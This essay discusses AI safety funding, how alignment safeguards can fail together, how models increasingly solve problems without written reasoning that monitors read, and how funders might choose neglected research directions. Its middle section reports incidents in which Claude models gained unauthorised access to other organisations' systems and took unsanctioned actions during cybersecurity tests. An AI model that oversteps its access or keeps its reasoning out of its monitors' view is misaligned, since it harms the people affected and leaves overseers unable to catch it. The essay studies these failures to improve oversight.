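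Limited capability is an unusual protection because developers are working to remove it. Suppose that, on a given occasion, there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of a serious covert attack. If it is capable, there is a 10% chance that its training has left it willing to attack, and if it attacks, there is a 30% chance that the safeguards miss it. The chance of harm is then 0.06%. If later models are capable of the attack 80% of the time and nothing else changes, the chance of harm rises to 2.4%. If these models are also better at avoiding detection, so that the safeguards miss 60% of attacks, it rises to 4.8%, 80 times the original figure.

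Rising capability can therefore act as a shared cause of failure. It removes one protection and weakens others, including the alignment techniques that depend on people's ability to judge a model's work. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and dangerous tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

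A funder who measures a safeguard's benefit today may undervalue it. In the example, halving the proportion of attacks that the safeguards miss lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points now, but by 2.4 points with the later models. The funder should estimate a technique's conditional failure probability for models capable of serious harm, because the other protections will matter most for those models.

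### Protections that read a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers often use a second model to check this text along with the first model's actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such checks possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the same work, adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

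Models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the previous best model tested, the figure was about six minutes. Solving a mathematics problem is different from planning harm, but the result suggests that written reasoning may leave out more of what a model is working out. If this trend continues, ordinary progress in AI could make written reasoning less informative, even if no developer intends it.

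Protections that read a model's written reasoning all lose evidence if the important reasoning never appears in the text. A test before release, a monitor during use and an investigation after an incident that all rely on this text share the weakness, even if they involve separate teams and software.

Suppose a developer has three such protections, and each independently misses 20% of the dangerous plans that a model writes down. All three would miss only 0.8% of those plans. But if the model doesn't write down its plan on 5% of dangerous occasions, and all three protections fail whenever that happens, they would fail together on about 5.8% of dangerous occasions. If unwritten plans became four times as common, that figure would rise to about 21% without any change in the protections.

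Monitors that also examine a model's actions would not always fail in these cases, because they have another source of evidence. However, AISI thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier AISI study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and examined five sources of evidence for overseeing AI, including models' behaviour, written reasoning and internal activity. It found that each can deteriorate in its own ways, and recommended investing in newer techniques as fallbacks.

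### Whether reading internal activity fails differently

One possible fallback is a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. It has an advantage when a model doesn't write down its reasoning, because the model must still process the information internally. The tool could therefore provide separate protection even if it is less reliable than reading the model's written reasoning.

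The translation tool could also share weaknesses with the monitors it is meant to support. If researchers check the translations mainly against what models write, they will know least about the tool's accuracy when models write nothing. If the same AI model reviews both the written reasoning and the translated activity, it may miss the same warning signs in both. Dung and Mai's doubts about using representation engineering on deceptive models apply here too.

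Researchers could find out how often the two kinds of monitor miss the same cases by testing both on the same planted misbehaviour. Suppose they plant 1,000 cases, some with written reasoning and some without. The monitor that reads the text misses 200, and the one that reads internal activity catches 700. If the second monitor catches 70% of the 200 cases the first missed, 60 get past both. If it catches 20% of them, 160 do. Its overall success rate is 70% either way, so a developer who published only that rate would leave out the figure a funder most needs, which is how many cases get past both monitors.

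The tests should also cover several generations of models. If the tool kept catching the missed cases as models wrote down less of their reasoning, that would be good evidence that it fails under different conditions. If both monitors got worse together, the tool would be less useful as a fallback, even if it still performed well on the original cases.

### Comparing the two records

AI developers have published only a few serious incidents, although their logs can be very large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the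 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This second search found no other cases as serious, but it could have missed any kind of incident that Claude does not recognise.

Nuclear analysts would recognise a shared cause in these four incidents. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. A configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet, while the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The mistake removed the barrier around the model and made the instructions false, which may have made Claude less cautious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as to the configuration.

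In a separate test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI has since tightened internet controls and added real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

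In all of these tests, the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off so that evaluators could measure what the models could do. The incidents therefore show that isolation and alignment training can fail, but not whether the missing safeguards would have failed at the same time. Similarly, if the only nuclear failures on record came from plants that had switched off their backup generators, engineers couldn't tell from those records whether the generators would have failed too.

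Neither record is fully public. Only the regulator, the laboratory and members of an industry body can use the nuclear database. However, the regulator can examine the underlying reports, and anyone can read the resulting parameters. AI developers have more control over what outsiders learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive internal data but redacted from the published report most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could be a first step towards a record covering several companies.

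AI systems also change too quickly for the nuclear method to work unchanged. The laboratory uses 15 years of data and updates its parameters every five years, which suits equipment that changes little. METR (2026) had already published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, by the time its October review of Anthropic's July models appeared. Software is difficult even in nuclear power, where Ma and colleagues report that work is still under way on whether operating experience can provide common-cause parameters for digital control systems.

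The AI record has an advantage over the nuclear one because researchers can repeat events. No one can repeatedly flood a nuclear plant to see which generators survive, but a developer can run a model through the same scenario thousands of times with different safeguards switched on. The results would apply only to that model and scenario, so researchers would need to repeat the tests for each new model.

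Developers could also record partial failures, as the nuclear industry does. Whenever one safeguard misses a dangerous action, they could note whether each of the others would have caught it, even if one of them stopped the action before it did any harm. If AI systems resemble nuclear plants in this respect, partial failures will greatly outnumber complete ones. A funder could pay an independent body to collect these records from several companies, which would give researchers direct evidence of which safeguards fail together before a catastrophe happens.

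## Where alignment money and researchers go, and how funders choose

Until someone builds a record of which AI safeguards fail together, funders have to rely on other evidence, such as how many people work on a research direction and how much money it receives. These figures are rough, and they measure effort, which is only loosely related to whether a technique would still work when others fail.

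### Who works on what

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts about 800 papers and posts from the year to 30 November 2025 into roughly 70 research directions. For most directions, it also estimates the number of full-time staff.

| Research direction | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment, which includes RLHF | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering of models' internal workings | 100–200 |
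| Safeguards that monitor or block a model in use | 100 or more |
| Activation engineering, a form of representation engineering | 20–100 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI, which checks outputs against a formal specification | 10–100 |
| Control, which aims to get useful work from models that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 2–20 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |

The ranges are wide because the reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. They left out policy work, most work on misuse and anything unpublished. They gave no estimate for debate. The reviewers used language models to help process the material and missed some of the models' errors. AE Studio, a company covered in the review, pointed out that its entry gave invented titles for three of its papers and listed a critique that did not exist. The reviewers have since corrected the entry.

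Adding up the estimates would count some people twice. For example, the reviewers name the same ten people under "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", and estimate 30–60 staff for each. Whether a direction looks neglected also depends on how the reviewers divided up the field. They grouped several training methods under iterative alignment but split interpretability into more than ten entries, so each interpretability entry looks small by comparison.

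Another count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), covers organisations and their full-time staff, including people who work on governance. One reader thought it had missed dozens of organisations that do at least some work on AI safety.

AI companies employ most of the people who work on iterative alignment, but their safety teams are a small part of their workforce. Arb Research estimates that these teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large companies, and less than 1% at one. These percentages cover only people, so they will become less informative as AI agents do more of the research.

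Company plans are also an imperfect guide to what their researchers do. Arb Research found no public alignment agenda for OpenAI, whereas Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published theirs. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on how little control he has over researchers: "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". If he is right, the incentives that lead independent teams to crowd into the same work could also affect researchers inside a company.

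### Where the money goes

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates how much the main philanthropic funders spend on AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
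| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |

Many of these numbers are best guesses. Longview's 2026 figure, for instance, is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year. The numbers also cover much more than alignment. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's money for AI resilience will go partly to biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

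The same dollar can appear in several funding totals. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes commitments to FAR.AI, a research organisation, from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Adding FAR.AI's total to its funders' totals would count that money twice.

The funders' decisions overlap as well. Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving. Both are also putting money into a new fund, Lightcone Commons, which will choose grants by the same process as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If one of these funders rejects a project, the others may therefore be more likely to reject it too. Coefficient Giving has been adding other donors, and it directed more than $200 million from them across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025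 Letter from the CEO*. But if the same grantmakers advise all the donors, the grantmakers' blind spots will still affect all the money.

Few figures show which techniques the money supports. Open Philanthropy made about $12 million in grants for technical alignment and oversight in 2024, by the count in Transformer's 2025 article *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In 2025, its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants, according to *Coefficient Giving*, MATS's description of a training placement with the team. Spending clearly grew, but probably not twelvefold, because the team also funds work outside alignment and oversight, such as helping new organisations to start.

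Individual grants can quickly change how well funded a research direction is. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a leading group in AI control. That is a lot of money for a direction that may have had as few as five full-time researchers in 2025. Funding for Scientist AI has changed even more, since Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million to its developer. A funder who relied on the 2025 staff estimates would still consider both directions neglected.

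Governments have supported a broader range of work through the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with other governments, companies and philanthropists. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, according to the UK government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government expected a second round at the time, but the institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026. Schmidt Sciences is also a backer, so the £27 million overlaps with the philanthropic totals too.

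The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a single programme, Safeguarded AI, which belongs to the guaranteed-safe direction. That is more than twice the total of all grants in the Alignment Project's first round.

### How funders choose directions

Coefficient Giving's technical team writes assessments of the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects. It interviews outside experts, reviews the literature before inviting applications, and approaches researchers about important work that few people are doing. In 2025, the team offered $40 million across 21 research areas.

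None of the three headings directly covers whether a technique would fail under the same conditions as existing ones. A grantmaker could consider this under importance, by estimating how much risk the technique would remove given the protections already in use. MATS does not mention such an estimate in its description of the work. Grantmakers may make such estimates privately, but publishing them would let researchers point out shared causes of failure that the grantmakers had missed.

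The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the Alignment Project's research into two challenges. The first is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them. The second is to design systems that do not attempt them. Funding both should produce more than one layer of protection, but a monitor from the first group and a training method from the second could both depend on people understanding what a model is doing.

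Krakovna recommended spreading research across different assumptions about advanced AI and listed some that were relatively neglected in 2017. These included that it would be only moderately similar to systems of the time, that it would use less popular learning algorithms, and that developers would build it from separate modules. In a modular system, some parts could check others or have deliberately limited abilities.

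She also looked for gaps in how researchers approached particular problems. She thought work on preventing harmful side effects needed a clearer definition of a side effect, whereas work on AI systems that game their reward signal was already abstract and needed more experiments. A funder could use the same method today by listing what each project assumes and looking for combinations that nobody has tried. This would make the funded research more varied, but the resulting safety techniques might still fail together.

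Krakovna also mentioned a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. Reviewers with similar training may all prefer the same kind of project, and a lottery would limit the effect of that preference. It would not help a proposal that reviewers had already rejected for looking strange.

MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, has described the research directions it supports as a diverse portfolio whose parts might be useful in different futures. These directions have included tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability, AI systems without goals and more theoretical work. Because every participant needs a mentor, such a programme can support only directions that already have experienced researchers with time to supervise.

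AE Studio looks for promising ideas that other researchers have overlooked. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that 15 people work on this. They look for "negative alignment taxes", methods that make a model both safer and more capable. One of their ideas is self-other overlap, which trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope of making it less likely to deceive them. The company's researchers have published work on applying this method to language models.

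Self-other overlap is unusual, but it may share the two weaknesses that Dung and Mai's table lists for representation engineering: early deception and dangerous generalisation. Testing both methods on the same deceptive models would show whether self-other overlap catches cases that representation engineering misses.

### What a survey of experts could add

Funders could ask many researchers which techniques they expect to fail together, instead of relying on a few grantmakers. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, interviewed 17, and found that researchers from different backgrounds judge the same evidence differently. They asked how useful research on human subjects is, how often the researchers do it and what prevents them from doing more. They did not ask the researchers to rank alignment techniques or judge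 which ones share failure conditions.

Technical researchers tended to value research on human subjects less than other researchers did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. RLHF and debate both depend on how well people judge what AI systems tell them, and experiments with people are the most direct way to study that. If technical researchers undervalue such experiments, the field may put too little effort into a weakness that several of its techniques share.

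The sample in Bo and colleagues' survey limits what a funder can conclude from it. They recruited mainly through one conference, only 32 of the 93 respondents were technical researchers, and 71% of respondents worked in academia. People at the companies that do most of the work on RLHF might answer differently.

A survey about shared failure would need to ask how likely one technique is to fail if another already has. For example, it could ask, "Suppose RLHF has failed because people can no longer judge a model's outputs. How likely is representation engineering to fail too?" This would be more useful than asking "How promising is representation engineering?", which combines the technique's chance of success, cost and reliability. Experts would be guessing, and they can share blind spots. But strong disagreement among them would show a funder where an experiment was most needed, and researchers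 could later compare the guesses with the results.

### A neglected direction may not be a distinct one

Weak-to-strong generalisation had an estimated 2–20 staff in 2025, far fewer than iterative alignment. In Dung and Mai's table, however, it fails under all five conditions that make RLHF fail, and also under collusion. More research might make it a better training method, but it is a poor choice for a funder who wants protection when RLHF fails.

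Scientist AI now has large government funding. In the table, none of the five conditions that make RLHF fail clearly makes Scientist AI fail too, although its performance at extreme levels of capability is uncertain. It could therefore add more protection than a research direction with much less funding, if it works and developers use it.

Safeguarded AI may be another well-funded exception. One goal of guaranteed-safe research is a gatekeeper that allows an AI system's action only if a proof shows that it meets a safety specification. People would not need to judge each action, and a sound checker would reject a false proof however persuasive the system was. The method would still fail if the specification left out an important kind of harm or if the model of the world behind the proof was wrong. Dung and Mai did not assess it, so the case for treating it as an exception rests on how it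 is supposed to work.

Suppose a neglected research direction has a 40% chance of producing a working technique, but the technique would fail in 90% of the cases where existing protections fail. A crowded direction has only a 10% chance of producing one, but its technique would fail in just 30% of those cases. If developers have a 50% chance of using either technique once it works, the neglected direction removes 2% of the existing risk on average and the crowded one removes 3.5%. The neglected direction would need a 70% chance of success to match the crowded one.

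For many research directions, Arb Research's reviewers recorded how difficult an alignment problem the work is meant to solve. These labels describe what researchers hope to achieve, so they cannot replace an analysis of how a technique would fail. The reviewers labelled activation engineering as aimed at the average case and debate as aimed at the worst case, in which the assumptions behind iterative alignment fail badly. Those assumptions include that models will not easily deceive people and that progress will be smooth. A funder who relied on the labels might choose debate as a backup for RLHF, but in Dung and Mai's table, debate fails under four of the five conditions under which RLHF fails, and representation engineering under only two.

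The number of research directions aimed at a problem is a similarly limited measure of protection against it. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* lists 24 directions aimed at the difficulty of specifying human values and six aimed at AI systems' incentive to resist shutdown or modification. Six directions that work in different ways could provide more protection against the second problem than 24 similar ones provide against the first, though the second may well deserve more attention.

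### The dispute over neglected directions

The growth in funding has strengthened the case for unfamiliar work. A poor grant takes money from a better project when money is scarce, but advocates of variety argue that when money is plentiful, the greater danger is that a good project gets nothing because it does not fit the usual criteria. Suppose ten conventional projects would each remove one unit of risk, and five unusual ones would each remove half a unit. A funder who can afford only ten projects should choose the conventional ones. A funder who can afford 15 but rejects the unusual ones forgoes two and a half units of risk reduction and gains only unspent money.

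Funders have to justify grants in advance, which favours projects with clear plans and measurable results. Advocates of this argument therefore want more small grants from people with independent judgement, followed by a review after six to twelve months. Manifund already does part of this by letting individual grantmakers decide for themselves. According to the bulletin, it made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, while Coefficient Giving's 226 public grants averaged about $1.8 million.

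Some advocates look for variety in researchers' worldviews. They might fund one team that wants AI systems to care about people and another that wants them to follow rules. Funding both could produce ideas that neither team would have had alone. But if both teams rely on similar training, dangerous generalisation could cause both projects to fail.

Sceptics reply that researchers may have avoided a direction because it is weak. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, after these tools did badly on practical tasks. If other teams do the same, sparse autoencoders will eventually look neglected even though researchers had good reason to leave them.

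Having few researchers is some evidence that a direction is weak, but how strong that evidence is depends on why researchers join a direction. Suppose 30% of all directions are promising, and researchers take up 60% of the promising ones and 20% of the weak ones. Only about 18% of the neglected directions are then promising. If competition for credit keeps researchers away from unusual work, so that they take up only 30% of the promising directions and still 20% of the weak ones, that share rises to about 27%, close to the 30% for all directions. A funder can often learn more by asking whether anyone has tried the idea and what happened, since a direction that failed a fair test deserves more suspicion than an untested one.

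Another objection is that the field lacks people more than money. EA Funds, which is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, expects a large increase in philanthropic money and thinks there are too few organisations to use it. Grantmakers are also scarce. If the OpenAI Foundation gave away $250 million this year with two staff, each would be responsible for $125 million. Every unusual project needs a supervisor who can tell whether it is making progress, and few people can do that for a new direction. This weakens the argument from plentiful money, because a poor project can still use up a good supervisor's time.

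The shortage of supervisors is less serious for research directions that draw on different people. An expert in formal proof who moves into guaranteed-safe research does not take a supervisor away from RLHF. The Alignment Project recruits from fields as different as computer science and cognitive science, and can give each project an experienced alignment researcher to consult, so newcomers can work without a supervisor who knows their exact approach. But if the same few advisers guide every project, they may steer the projects towards similar ideas.

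Small efforts may also achieve nothing where returns increase with scale. An average Manifund grant would not pay for several specialists or a large training run, and even the Alignment Project's maximum grant of £1 million may be too little to test a technique on a very capable model.

That is a good reason not to leave every neglected direction with only a token grant, but a cheap pilot can still answer a narrow question, such as whether a technique catches any failures that RLHF misses on a small model. Funding in stages works only if some funder will pay for the second stage. Coefficient Giving appears willing to, since it encourages promising grantees to propose larger plans.

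Developers may not use even a successful technique if its safety tax is high. AE Studio therefore looks for methods with a negative tax, which developers would want to use anyway. But companies already have a commercial reason to develop such methods, so a philanthropic grant may add less there than elsewhere. This approach could also exclude the most distinct techniques, since Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI and iterated amplification to have a high safety tax.

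The public funding they recommend would pay for research on such techniques but would not make anyone use them, so a funder who supports one needs a plausible idea of who would use it. A government might require the technique for dangerous systems, or a company might apply it only to high-risk actions, where the extra cost is easier to accept. The next grant could also be better spent on making the technique cheaper than on making it more reliable. If developers have only a 10% chance of using a technique, raising that to 20% doubles its expected protection.
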